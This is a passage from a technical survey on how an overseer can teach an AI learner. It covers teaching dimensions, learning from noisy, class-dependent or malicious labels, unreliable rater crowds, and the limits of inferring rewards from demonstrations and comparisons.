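No two of these combinations clash, so ten examples can teach all 20 policies. Fewer would not be enough, because each combination has 20 neighbours that differ from it in one policy, and one combination in each neighbouring pair needs an example about that policy. That makes an average of ten examples per combination. But few overseers who say that A is on would mean to say anything about B. The no-clash dimension is therefore a limit on what collusion-free teaching could achieve, and a poor guide to how a learner should read an ordinary person's examples.

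The arrangement works because choosing between A and B conveys a second bit. Kirkpatrick and colleagues show that if d examples are enough for no-clash teaching over n cases, the class has at most 2^d × C(n,d) rules, where C(n,d) is the number of ways to choose d cases. Simon proves that classes reach this limit only when d is 1. With 2^20 cases, one example can single out any of 2^21 rules, because the choice of case conveys 20 bits and the label conveys one.

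No-clash teaching can take far fewer examples than recursive teaching. Simon's examples come from tournaments in which every player meets every other and there are no draws. Each player has a rule, which covers that player and everyone the player beat. To teach a player's rule, the teacher shows that player. For any two players, the winner falls outside the loser's rule, so the two rules do not clash, and one example is enough for each rule. But for some of these tournaments the recursive teaching dimension grows with the logarithm of the number of players. With 2^20 players, Simon's formula guarantees a dimension of at least 7.

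### Teaching compared with learning from random cases

The *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension* of a class is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 20 for the 20 policies and 1 for thresholds, because no threshold makes a lower number positive and a higher one negative. A learner given random labelled cases needs on the order of d/ε of them to reduce its error to ε, where d is the VC dimension.

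Each class in this table has 2^20 rules, except the last, which has one more:

| What the overseer may want | VC dimension | Teaching dimension | Recursive | No-clash | Learner's questions, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any setting of 20 policies | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| A threshold on a line | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| To forbid exactly one of 2^20 situations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,048,575 |
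| To forbid at most one of 2^20 situations | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

A class with a low VC dimension can still have a high ordinary teaching dimension, as the last row illustrates. Its recursive teaching dimension is limited, however. Mansouri and Zilles give an upper bound of about 39.4d² − 3.6d for a class with VC dimension d. The recursive teaching dimension can be 5/3 times d. Theorists have conjectured that it grows at most linearly in d, and nobody has found a counterexample.

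The general proofs of such upper bounds use a greedy procedure to build a teaching set. Each step adds the k labelled cases that leave the fewest possible rules, until only one rule remains. The procedure can end on any rule, because bounding the number of examples needed to teach the easiest rule in every class is enough to bound the recursive dimension. Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, found that the procedure works poorly when k is small. When k is 1, the number of examples can grow with the logarithm of the number of rules, which is no better than halving the class each time. When k is between 2 and a small fraction of d, it can still grow with the logarithm of that logarithm.

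Compton and colleagues' example for k = 1, where the greedy method adds one example at a time, uses rectangles in the plane, arranged in N levels. All the rectangles on a level contain that level's central point, and each level has more than twice as many rectangles as all the lower levels together. The most informative single example labels the top level's central point as outside the rectangle. This removes only the top level, and the same happens at each lower level. The teaching set therefore grows to at least N examples, although some rectangle in the class has a much smaller one. Compton and colleagues take this as evidence against greedy methods with small k, not against the conjecture. An overseer who always adds the single most informative example may likewise use far more examples than necessary.

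It is also unknown whether the no-clash dimension can exceed the VC dimension. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) offers a proof that it cannot, but the proof relies on a false lemma. The lemma implies that in every class of VC dimension d, some d labelled cases fit exactly one rule. The Warmuth class, tabulated in *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2019), is a counterexample. It has ten rules over five cases and a VC dimension of 2, but any two labelled cases that fit one of its rules also fit another. The class does not disprove the bound, because its no-clash dimension is also 2.

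*On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) shows that two examples are always enough for no-clash teaching of one family of rules, where the previous bound was five. Each rule in the family picks out a point in a network together with its immediate neighbours, and the network can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing lines.

An overseer may have to choose examples from cases that already have labels, instead of from every possible case. The corresponding problem is *sample compression*, in which one party keeps a few examples from a labelled sample and another must recover every label in the sample from them. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that on the order of d² log² d examples and d log² d extra bits are enough, however large the sample. The previous bound was exponential in d. A team of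 AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof.

Most of the examples in this scheme do not need labels, so they convey information only through which cases were chosen. The unlabelled cases divide the rules into groups, with rules in the same group agreeing on all of those cases. The first rule in each group, in an order fixed beforehand, gets a vote. A smaller number of labelled examples, on the order of d log d, then sets the weight of each vote.

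### Teaching a learner that fits weights

The learners described so far discard rules that do not fit the examples. On a continuous line, such a learner never gets down to a single threshold, because a gap always remains between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. Liu and Zhu point out that training algorithms used in practice do pick a single rule, and that a teacher who knows how they pick can use this. A support vector machine (SVM) places its boundary midway between the nearest examples on each side, so two examples, one on each side of the threshold and equally far from it, teach the threshold exactly.

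Liu and Zhu study learners that choose a list of weights θ to minimise

Σ ℓ(xᵢ·θ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The first part measures how badly the weights fit the examples. The second pulls the weights towards zero with a strength λ, and acts as a prior. For a teacher who can construct any input, the smallest teaching sets are:

| What the teacher wants to convey | Ridge regression | SVM | Logistic regression |
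|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, no constant term | 1 | ⌈λ‖θ‖²⌉ | ⌈λ‖θ‖²/0.278⌉ |
| Exact weights and a constant term | 2 | 2⌈λ‖θ‖²/2⌉ | 2⌈λ‖θ‖²/0.557⌉ |
| Decision boundary only, no constant term | – | 1 | 1 |
| Decision boundary only, with a constant term | – | 2 | 2 |

The brackets mean rounding up. In the second row, the SVM and logistic figures are correct apart from a rounding effect, and ‖θ‖ leaves out the constant term. None of the figures depends on the number of weights. For ridge regression, which fits a numerical target by squared error, the single example can have the desired weights as its input and ‖θ‖² + λ as its target value. One example can then teach a million weights, because the input lists all of them and each number in it can carry any number of bits.

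SVMs and logistic regression limit how much any one example can change the weights, so overcoming a strong prior takes more examples. If λ is 1 and ‖θ‖² is 9, an SVM without a constant term needs nine examples and logistic regression needs 33. Doubling λ raises these to 18 and 65. Teaching only the boundary doesn't require these extra examples, because the teacher can aim for smaller weights in the right proportions.

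### Teaching a reward by demonstration

An overseer who teaches by demonstration can also choose which situation to demonstrate in. Mansouri and colleagues cite work on teaching sequential tasks going back to Cakmak and Lopes in 2012.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features and the overseer always demonstrates the best behaviour. Each alternative the overseer passed over then gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy. These inequalities can never identify the exact reward, because doubling all the weights preserves every inequality and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all. As with decision boundaries, the overseer can therefore teach at most how to behave.

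In the grid world with a rug, suppose the overseer dislikes each step and each square of rug, and the learner has to find out how many steps are as bad as one rug square. The overseer takes two extra steps to avoid a rug square in one demonstration, and crosses a rug square to save four steps in another. The answer is therefore between two and four. Detours on a grid always add an even number of steps, so these two demonstrations settle every choice about a single rug square, much as two examples settle a threshold, but they leave open whether to take six extra steps to avoid two rug squares. The learner needs a third demonstration for that choice, unless the overseer knows the learner will never face it.

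In general, a set of demonstrations is sufficient if its inequalities imply those that demonstrations in every situation would produce. Finding the smallest sufficient set requires knowing which situations the learner will face and which alternatives it thinks the overseer had. It also assumes that the overseer and the learner describe situations by the same features, since a mismatch can leave errors that no demonstration corrects.

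### What a weaker overseer may lack

These results require a teacher who knows the target exactly, knows how the learner learns, and can compute the teaching set. Goldman and Mathias proved that a teacher with unlimited computation can teach any class that an efficient algorithm could identify by asking a rich set of questions about examples, and that the learner can be efficient too. In scalable oversight, however, the teacher has less computation than the learner.

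Overseers often cannot state the rule they want, even if they can judge a case once they see it. The learner then has to find informative cases itself, and the last column of the earlier table shows how many questions this takes. A threshold takes 20 questions instead of two examples, but a single forbidden situation may take more than a million questions instead of one example. An overseer who cannot think of rare exceptions therefore loses most of the advantage of teaching. Teaching also fails when the overseer is confidently wrong about the target. Two examples, one on each side of the wrong threshold, teach that threshold perfectly, and a minimal teaching set has no extra example to contradict a mistaken label.

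Not knowing the learner can hurt teaching just as much. Suppose the overseer knows the target but not the learner's hypothesis class, and gets no response from the learner. For any case the overseer leaves out, the class might contain a rule that differs from the target only on that case, so the only safe teaching set is the complete list of cases. An overseer that knows the learner partly may convey only part of the target. In the ridge regression example, if ‖θ‖² is 1 and the overseer thinks λ is 1 when it is really 3, the learner ends up with weights in the right proportions but half the intended size.

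Interaction can make up for much of the overseer's ignorance about the learner. In an extended version of their paper, Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2020) point to work by Dasgupta and others on teachers with limited information about the learner. Suppose, for example, that the learner follows the majority of the rules it still considers possible, and the overseer corrects it whenever it is wrong. Each correction eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so 2^20 rules allow at most 20 corrections, and the overseer never has to know what the rules are. But the overseer has to find the learner's mistakes, and a stronger learner's remaining mistakes may be in the cases that the overseer finds hardest to judge.

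Mansouri and colleagues analyse a more cooperative interaction, in which the teacher sees the learner's current rule after every example. The learner's preferences may depend on that rule and on which other rules are still possible. With suitable preferences, the number of examples grows only in proportion to the VC dimension, whereas the best general bounds for teaching in one batch grow with its square. In the Warmuth class, one example is enough to teach any rule, compared with two in no-clash teaching and three in recursive teaching.

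This last result again looks like a code. Five cases with two possible labels make ten labelled examples, one for each of the ten rules. It passes Mansouri and colleagues' version of the collusion test because the learner keeps the first rule it adopts as long as that rule fits, so the order of the examples settles any clash. They acknowledge that theorists do not yet understand collusion well in sequential teaching. They also assume that the teacher and the learner share a preference function. A developer training a large language model has no such function to consult, and can only estimate from experiments which rules the model will prefer.

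Even an overseer who knows the target and the learner may be unable to compute the best examples. Each example rules out some alternatives to the target, and finding the fewest examples that together rule out all of them is the set cover problem. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance efficiently. No-clash teaching is no easier. For the planar networks that Khazaliya and Kuske studied, two examples are always enough, but deciding whether one is enough is NP-complete.

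The minimum number of examples is easier to approximate when the target rule is fixed. For a class of 2^20 rules, an overseer who repeatedly picks the example that eliminates the most remaining rival rules will use at most about 15 times that minimum. This is consistent with Compton and colleagues' result, which concerns the easiest rule in a class and compares the greedy set with the VC dimension. But the overseer has to count how many rivals each possible example would eliminate, and nobody can list the rules that a large language model might learn.

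## Learning from labels that are sometimes wrong

An overseer who sometimes makes mistakes has to supply more labels than a minimal teaching set contains. The number of extra labels depends on the pattern of the mistakes. If the mistakes are random, the learner can reach any accuracy given enough labels. If they recur on the same kind of case, or a hostile rater chooses them, some error can remain no matter how many labels the learner gets.

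### Random mistakes

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the simplest model, *random classification noise*. Cases are drawn at random, and the overseer labels each one wrongly with probability η, below one half, regardless of the case and of the other labels. Angluin and Laird's learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Discarding every rule that disagrees with even one example, which a learner can do when the labels are perfect, could discard the right rule when they are noisy.

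To see why this works, take a rule that is wrong on a fraction r of cases. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, which has probability r(1 − η), or if the rule is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − r)η. Adding these gives

disagreement rate = η + r(1 − 2η).

The right rule has r = 0 and disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. Rules with more error disagree with more of the labels. Noise therefore keeps the rules in the same order but shrinks the differences between them. At η = 0.3, a rule with 10% error disagrees with 34% of the labels and the right rule with 30%, a gap of 4 percentage points instead of the 10 there would be without noise.

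Detecting a gap of size g takes a number of labels proportional to 1/g², so shrinking every gap by the factor 1 − 2η multiplies the number by 1/(1 − 2η)². Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves that with N candidate rules,

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

labels are enough for the chosen rule to have an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For the assistant with 2^20 candidate rules, an error of 10% and δ = 1%, this comes to about 6,000 labels at η = 0.1, 24,000 at 0.3 and 383,000 at 0.45. Without noise, Angluin and Laird's simpler formula gives 185.

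Part of that increase comes from a loose proof, and Laird later replaced the 1/ε² with 1/ε. The right rule and a rule with error ε differ on a fraction ε of cases, and only labels on those cases help the learner choose between them. Choosing takes on the order of 1/(1 − 2η)² such labels, and so 1/ε times as many labels overall. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends this to any class of VC dimension d, for which on the order of d/(ε(1 − 2η)²) labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Diochnos reports that Simon proved a lower bound of the same form, so no method can avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2η)².

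The same factor follows from channel capacity. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, derive a lower bound on the number of examples by dividing the bits the learner must acquire about the target by the bits one noisy example carries. One label carries at most 1 − H(η) bits, which is between 0.72 and 1 times (1 − 2η)². For natural classes such as linear rules, they also add a factor of log(1/ε) to earlier lower bounds, provided the noise rate is bounded away from zero.

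The table below compares the lower bound for the 20 yes-or-no policies with majority voting on each policy. Majority voting here is the same as choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements.

| Noise rate | Capacity of one label, in bits | Labels needed, at least | Labels with majority voting, for under 3% chance of any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 38 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 169 | 1,020 |
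| 0.45 | 0.007 | 2,770 | about 17,500 |

Majority voting uses about five or six times the minimum number of labels. Raising the noise rate from 0.1 to 0.45 has a much larger effect, multiplying both columns by 70 or more. An overseer who is right 55% of the time can still convey the rule, but only with thousands of independent judgments.

The learner does not have to know the noise rate η in advance. As labels accumulate, the best-fitting rule's disagreement rate approaches η, so the learner can estimate η from the labels. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on as upper limits on η until the best rule fits well enough. This only works if the right rule is among the candidates and the mistakes are random. If an overseer consistently applied a wrong candidate rule, that rule would fit every label and the learner would estimate a noise rate of zero.

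Because random mistakes average out, a model's predictions can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Das, Dhillon and colleagues proved that, in one linear setting, retraining the model on those predictions can improve it further (*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, 2025).

### Mistakes that depend on the answer or the case

Overseers often make one kind of mistake more than the other. Under *class-dependent noise*, they approve an unacceptable output with probability π₀ and reject an acceptable one with probability π₁. In *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces*, Reeve and Kabán (2019) assume only that π₀ + π₁ is below 1, so either rate can exceed one half.

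Suppose an overseer approves 60% of unacceptable outputs and rejects 10% of acceptable ones. A learner that follows the majority label approves everything, because the overseer approves both kinds more than half the time. If the learner raises its cut-off from 50% to 75% approval, it classifies both kinds correctly, because 75% lies between their approval rates of 60% and 90%. In general, the correct cut-off is (1 + π₀ − π₁)/2, where π₀ is the share of unacceptable outputs the overseer approves and π₁ is the share of acceptable outputs it rejects.

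The learner needs to know the two error rates to set it. If some outputs are certainly acceptable and others certainly unacceptable, the learner can estimate both rates from the labels, because the lowest approval rate is then π₀ and the highest is 1 − π₁. With more labels, its error then approaches that of the best possible rule. Reeve and Kabán show that learning is about as fast as without noise if these clear cases are common enough, and slower if they occur only among rare outputs. Without clear cases, the learner cannot distinguish a lenient overseer from a strict one who sees only fairly good outputs.

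*Massart noise* allows the error rate to differ from case to case, as long as it never exceeds some bound η below one half. This describes an overseer who errs more often on hard cases but is still more likely to be right than wrong on each one. The correct answer is therefore the more common label in every case, so the right rule still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels. More labels bring the learner's error down to zero, as they do for random noise. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) describes the statistical difference between the two kinds of noise as minor when all the labels come from one source.

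Having several sources makes any noise more expensive. Hanashiro and colleagues study k sources that share one right rule, for instance review teams that handle different kinds of request. With clean labels, the total number needed is on the order of (d + k)/ε. With labels that are wrong a quarter of the time, it is at least on the order of

d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε).

For 50 teams, a VC dimension of 20 and a target within one percentage point of the best possible, the number of labels needed rises from 7,000 to 102,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The extra labels are for checking that the rule works for each team, because telling a disagreement rate of 25% from one of 26% takes on the order of 10,000 labels. In this example, learning each team's rule from scratch takes fewer labels, at 2,000 per team. Massart noise further increases the number of labels needed for very complex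 rules if the learner has to match the best achievable rate for each team without knowing that rate.

### Mistakes that a hostile rater chooses

A rater who wants to mislead the learner does little more harm than random noise if chance decides which labels the rater may change. Diochnos calls this setting *malicious classification noise*. Each label has a probability η of falling under the rater's control, and the rater can use all the earlier examples to decide whether to flip it. Diochnos shows that picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels needs no more labels in this setting than under random noise.

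Kearns and Li's *malicious noise* also lets the rater replace the case. The effect is much worse, because the rater can concentrate the false labels on a few decisive cases. Diochnos's proof of their limit uses two cases and two candidate rules. The rules agree on the common case, which has probability 1 − ε, and disagree on the rare one, which has probability ε. Whenever the hostile rater gets a turn, the rater shows the rare case with the wrong label. The learner therefore sees the rare case with the right label at rate (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label at rate η. These rates are equal when

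η = ε/(1 + ε).

At that noise rate, the data look the same whichever rule is right. The sample contains zero bits about the target, so more data cannot help. Gentile and Helmbold describe adversarial noise as an attempt to minimize the mutual information between the target and the sample.

If a fraction η of the examples is malicious, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). This limit is 11% when 10% of examples are malicious and 43% when 30% are. From a third upwards, no learner can guarantee doing better than guessing. Random mistakes at a rate of 30% impose no such limit. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that in several adversarial models the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the best possible error.

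More data helps when the noise rate is below the limit, but the learner needs more of it as the noise rate approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples if the noise rate is Δ below the limit. With d = 20 and a target error ε of 10%, the limit is a noise rate of 9.1%. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 550 examples at a noise rate of 5% and 2,700 at 8%.

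### Errors that remain at any sample size

Even an honest overseer may be wrong more often than right on some kinds of case, a possibility that Massart's condition rules out. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) covers this situation with a quantity called *relative signal strength*, which compares how strongly the noisy labels favour the right answer on a case with how strongly clean labels would. For yes-or-no questions with definite answers, it equals 1 − 2e if the overseer's error rate e on that kind of case is at most one half, and zero otherwise. It replaces the single factor 1 − 2η from random noise with one that can differ from case to case.

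Let s be the share of cases where the signal strength is at or below some level κ. Zhu and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, every learning method has some problem on which its expected error exceeds the best possible by at least

s/2 + (a term proportional to 1/(κ√n)),

where n is the number of labels. The second term vanishes as labels accumulate, and the first does not. They also prove an upper bound for a learner that ignores the noise and simply fits the labels as well as possible. Its excess error is at most s plus a term that shrinks like √(d/n)/κ, up to logarithmic factors, provided its class includes the rule that best predicts the noisy labels.

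Suppose the reviewer who does not know that two drugs interact sees that interaction in 8% of prescriptions and usually approves them wrongly, while making random mistakes on 30% of the others. A learner that fits the labels will end up with an error of at most 8%, however many labels it gets, and no method can guarantee less than 4%. The lower bound is smaller because it allows for a learner that knows which cases are unreliable. That learner can guess on them and be right half the time, while one that trusts the labels will be wrong on all of them.

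This gives a formal test for whether errors are random or systematic. For any kind of case the learner can recognise, errors average out if the right answer is the most frequent label and persist if a wrong answer is. Which of these happens can depend on who does the labelling. If 40% of a hospital's reviewers do not know about the interaction, a randomly chosen reviewer mislabels the case 40% of the time, and pooling many reviewers' labels reveals the right answer. If 60% do not know, pooling makes the learner more confident of the wrong answer.

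A learner can still learn from labels that are usually wrong if it knows to reverse them, but Zhu and colleagues' bound applies to learners that have only the noisy labels and make no further assumptions. The learner that raised its cut-off for the lenient overseer did better because it assumed that the overseer's error rates were the same for every case. A learner that already knows pharmacology might also do better, if training does not push it to reproduce the reviewer's mistakes.

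Zhu and colleagues applied the noise-ignoring method to CIFAR-N, a set of images with real human labelling mistakes. They fitted only a linear rule to the descriptions produced by a network that had learned to describe images without labels. This achieved the best results on the benchmark at the time. The method seems well suited to a small set of candidate rules, because such a set leaves the learner little room to fit individual mistakes, and the unlabelled images had already supplied most of what the learner needed.

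### What a learner can compute from noisy labels

The sample sizes above assume that the learner can find the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Angluin and Laird showed that this search is intractable in general. Other methods avoid the search for some classes of rules. Angluin and Laird give an efficient one for k-CNF formulas, a class of logical rules that includes simple conjunctions.

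Even when label errors are random, a computationally efficient learner may need more labels than the information bound requires. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) studies *halfspaces*, rules that add up a case's weighted features and approve it if the total passes a threshold. The paper assumes that no case falls within a distance γ of the boundary. About 1/(γ²ε) labels contain enough information to reach an error of ε, but the paper's efficient algorithm uses about 1/(γ²ε²), and the paper gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid some such gap. At an error of 1%, the difference is roughly a hundredfold.

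Under Massart noise, the gap between what is possible in principle and what efficient algorithms guarantee is larger, and it affects the error rate itself. Suppose the overseer is wrong 40% of the time on 1% of cases and never wrong on the rest. The right halfspace then disagrees with only 0.4% of the labels. In principle, a learner can get close to that rate with a number of labels roughly proportional to the number of features. But the efficient algorithms that work for every distribution of cases guarantee only a disagreement rate close to 40%, the overseer's error rate on the worst cases.

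*Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) gives strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a disagreement rate below η. The result covers *statistical-query* algorithms, which query averages over the data, such as how often a feature goes with approval, and receive answers accurate to within some tolerance. To guarantee a rate below η, such an algorithm needs either a number of queries or a level of precision that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features. This holds even if nearly all the labels are correct and every case has an error rate of either zero or η.

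The result covers nearly all known learning algorithms, because they fit the statistical-query model, but it does not cover methods based on Gaussian elimination. It is also a worst-case result. Nasser and Tiegel cite efficient algorithms that do better when the cases follow certain well-behaved distributions, and the problem becomes easy if mistakes are so rare that a sample large enough to learn from is likely to contain none. A strong learner can therefore use more computing power to recover more of what the labels contain, but it may not be able to recover all of it with any realistic amount of computing power.

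### Crowds in which most raters are unreliable

An overseer may collect labels from many people or models without knowing which to trust. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, suppose that only a fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the overseer's judgments on average and their errors are independent. The others may answer at random, or collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The overseer wants to find the best fraction β of a large set of items.

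If α is below one half, the learner cannot tell from the ratings which raters share the overseer's values. The unreliable raters can behave exactly like the reliable ones, except that they shuffle the items and so rate the wrong ones highly. The data then contain two equally coherent groups with opposed opinions.

The overseer can resolve this by judging a few items personally. The reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a group containing a fraction α of the crowd, and at most 1/α separate groups of that size can exist. The overseer rates some randomly chosen items and keeps the group whose ratings match best. Two raters seldom rate the same items, so the method has to infer each rater's missing ratings from patterns across the whole crowd. The overseer judges items after the crowd does, so that the unreliable raters cannot adapt to the overseer's judgments.

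For the chosen items to be on average within ε of the best in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of trusted judgments that suffices is on the order of

log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²).

This number does not depend on the size of the crowd. When α is no larger than β, any method needs at least on the order of 1/(βε²) judgments, so this one is nearly optimal in the number of judgments the overseer must make. If α, β and ε are all 0.1, about 1,000 judgments are necessary and about 7,000 are sufficient, ignoring constants.

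The theorem requires far too many ratings from each rater, on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴), which is 100 million in the same example. Steinhardt and colleagues say this number is probably not optimal, and later work on yes-or-no questions found a much lower requirement. *A Data Prism* (2017) shows that a constant amount of trusted data can be enough to make use of a large dataset of which only a small part is relevant. If reliable raters are wrong with probability p, each rater has to judge more than log(1/α)/log(2 − 2p) randomly assigned items. If more than one rater in 16 is reliable and reliable raters make no random mistakes, four items each are enough. If p is 0.3 and one rater in 16 is reliable, each rater needs nine.

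*A Data Prism* proves that with fewer items per rater, the ratings may contain no information about the true answers. Suppose exactly one rater in 16 is reliable and each rater judges four items. Four yes-or-no answers have 16 possible patterns, and the reliable raters all give the true one. If the unreliable raters divide themselves equally among the other 15, every pattern is equally common whatever the truth is, as if the raters had answered at random.

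*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) generalised the approach beyond ratings. In *list-decodable learning*, only a fraction α of the data is genuine, and the learner produces a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. This works because false data that resemble the genuine data shift the answer only a little, and the learner can separate false data that differ a lot into their own cluster. Each large cluster supplies a candidate for the list.

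In the companion *semi-verified* model, the overseer also supplies a small set of verified examples. The unverified data produce a list of m candidate answers, and on the order of log m verified examples should be enough for the overseer to choose among them. If one of 16 candidates is exactly right, for example, four well-chosen labels can identify it.

Verified examples that only choose from a list of candidate answers cannot make the best candidate more accurate. When at most half of the data is genuine, Charikar and colleagues' method for estimating an average has an error of about σ/√α, where α is the fraction of genuine data and σ measures its spread. If a tenth of the data is genuine, the best answer on the list may be off by about three times that spread. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) therefore looks for short lists that contain a much more accurate answer,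 which would also improve learning from a small verified set. It cites the best achievable rates for semi-verified learning as an open question.

The trusted judgments also have to be right on average. Steinhardt and colleagues allow for random mistakes in them, but define a reliable rater as one who tends to agree with the overseer. If the overseer does not know that the two drugs interact, their ratings will favour the raters who do not know it either, and the method will discard the pharmacists if they form a separate group.

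## What stays undetermined however much feedback arrives

Even an overseer who never makes a mistake can leave the learner unsure what the overseer wants. If two sets of values would lead the overseer to give the same feedback with the same probabilities in every situation, the learner cannot tell which set is right, however much feedback it receives. Statisticians would say the values are not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine them.

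*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes each kind of feedback by grouping together the reward functions that produce the same feedback. Unlimited data can identify the right group, but the learner has to rely on its prior to choose a function within it. This ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group calls for the same behaviour, and the feedback is sufficient if that holds for every group.

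### Rankings and strength of preference

Suppose one overseer gives three outcomes the utilities 0, 6 and 8, and another gives them 0, 6 and 20. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so error-free comparisons between outcomes cannot distinguish the two overseers. But they disagree about an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes. Its average utility is 4 for the first overseer, who prefers the middle outcome, and 10 for the second, who prefers the gamble. The ranking alone therefore does not determine whether a learner should take the gamble.

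Asking directly about the gamble settles this with one answer, and more such questions can measure the utilities. The first overseer is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best one, and the second is indifferent at 30%. Ten error-free answers can locate either overseer's percentage to within 0.1 points. This fixes the utilities except for their zero point and unit, which do not affect choices between gambles.

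Random mistakes can also reveal strength of preference. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the two-option case of the choice model that Jeon and colleagues use, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is utility and β is the overseer's reliability. Rearranging gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(u(x) − u(y)).

The frequency of each choice therefore measures a difference in utility. If β is 0.25, both overseers choose the middle outcome over the worst 82% of the time, but the first chooses the best over the middle 62% of the time and the second does so 97% of the time. If both overseers are equally likely beforehand, one comparison of the best and middle outcomes gives the learner about 0.16 bits about which overseer it has. If the overseers made no errors, that comparison would give it no information, because both would always choose the best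 outcome.

The learner can decide about the even gamble without knowing β by checking whether the best outcome beats the middle one more reliably than the middle one beats the worst.

This method depends on the exact form of the mistakes. If each overseer instead errs 30% of the time on every comparison, the learner can infer only the ranking from the frequencies. The method also becomes impractical with very reliable overseers. At β = 5, the first overseer would choose the middle outcome over the best about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a learner would need tens of thousands of labels to measure the gap.

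### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out the ambiguity for tasks with many steps, where a reward function scores each transition from one state to the next. The table shows what would remain undetermined with unlimited data if the learner knows the environment and the overseer's choice model, including β.

| Feedback | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations of every best action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
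| Demonstrations with Bradley–Terry-style errors, in every state | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average |
| Exact total score of each complete run | Shaping that is zero at the start, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments of runs | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments much more |
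| Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete runs | Shaping that is equal at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable transitions |

*Shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards. In effect, the learner gains a bonus when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. Over a complete run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so shaping cannot change which run from a given start is best. A fragment of a run can end before the learner loses the bonus, so comparisons of fragments reveal shaping.

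Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the learner only has to find the best behaviour in the same environment. The exception is the ambiguity left by error-free comparisons, because they do not show which risks to take.

Using a reward function inferred from demonstrations is more dangerous in a new environment than in the training environment. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes in training. Reward function A gives 5 for either outcome, while reward function B gives 0 for the first and 10 for the second. The action is worth 5 on average under both, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely after deployment, the action is still worth 5 under A but only 1 under B. The demonstrations therefore don't determine whether the learner should choose this action or a safe alternative worth 3.

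Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the feedback depends only on the expected value of each action, the learned reward can give any value to actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. The result holds only when rewards depend on the outcome as well as the action. Comparing the outcomes directly would resolve the ambiguity in the example, and demonstrations in several environments would also narrow the set of possible rewards.

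### Preferences and mistakes

All of this assumes the learner knows how the overseer turns preferences into choices. A reviewer who does not know that two drugs interact gives the same approvals as one who knows and does not mind, so a learner that sees only the approvals cannot tell whether the reviewer is mistaken or has an unusual preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner sees the behaviour p(R) and must infer both R and p. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner always turns one into the other. Whatever the learner then does, its *regret* (the shortfall from the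 best achievable result) is at least half of the greatest possible under some reward function.

More observation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already predicts the person perfectly, including in situations that have not come up.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour:

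- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
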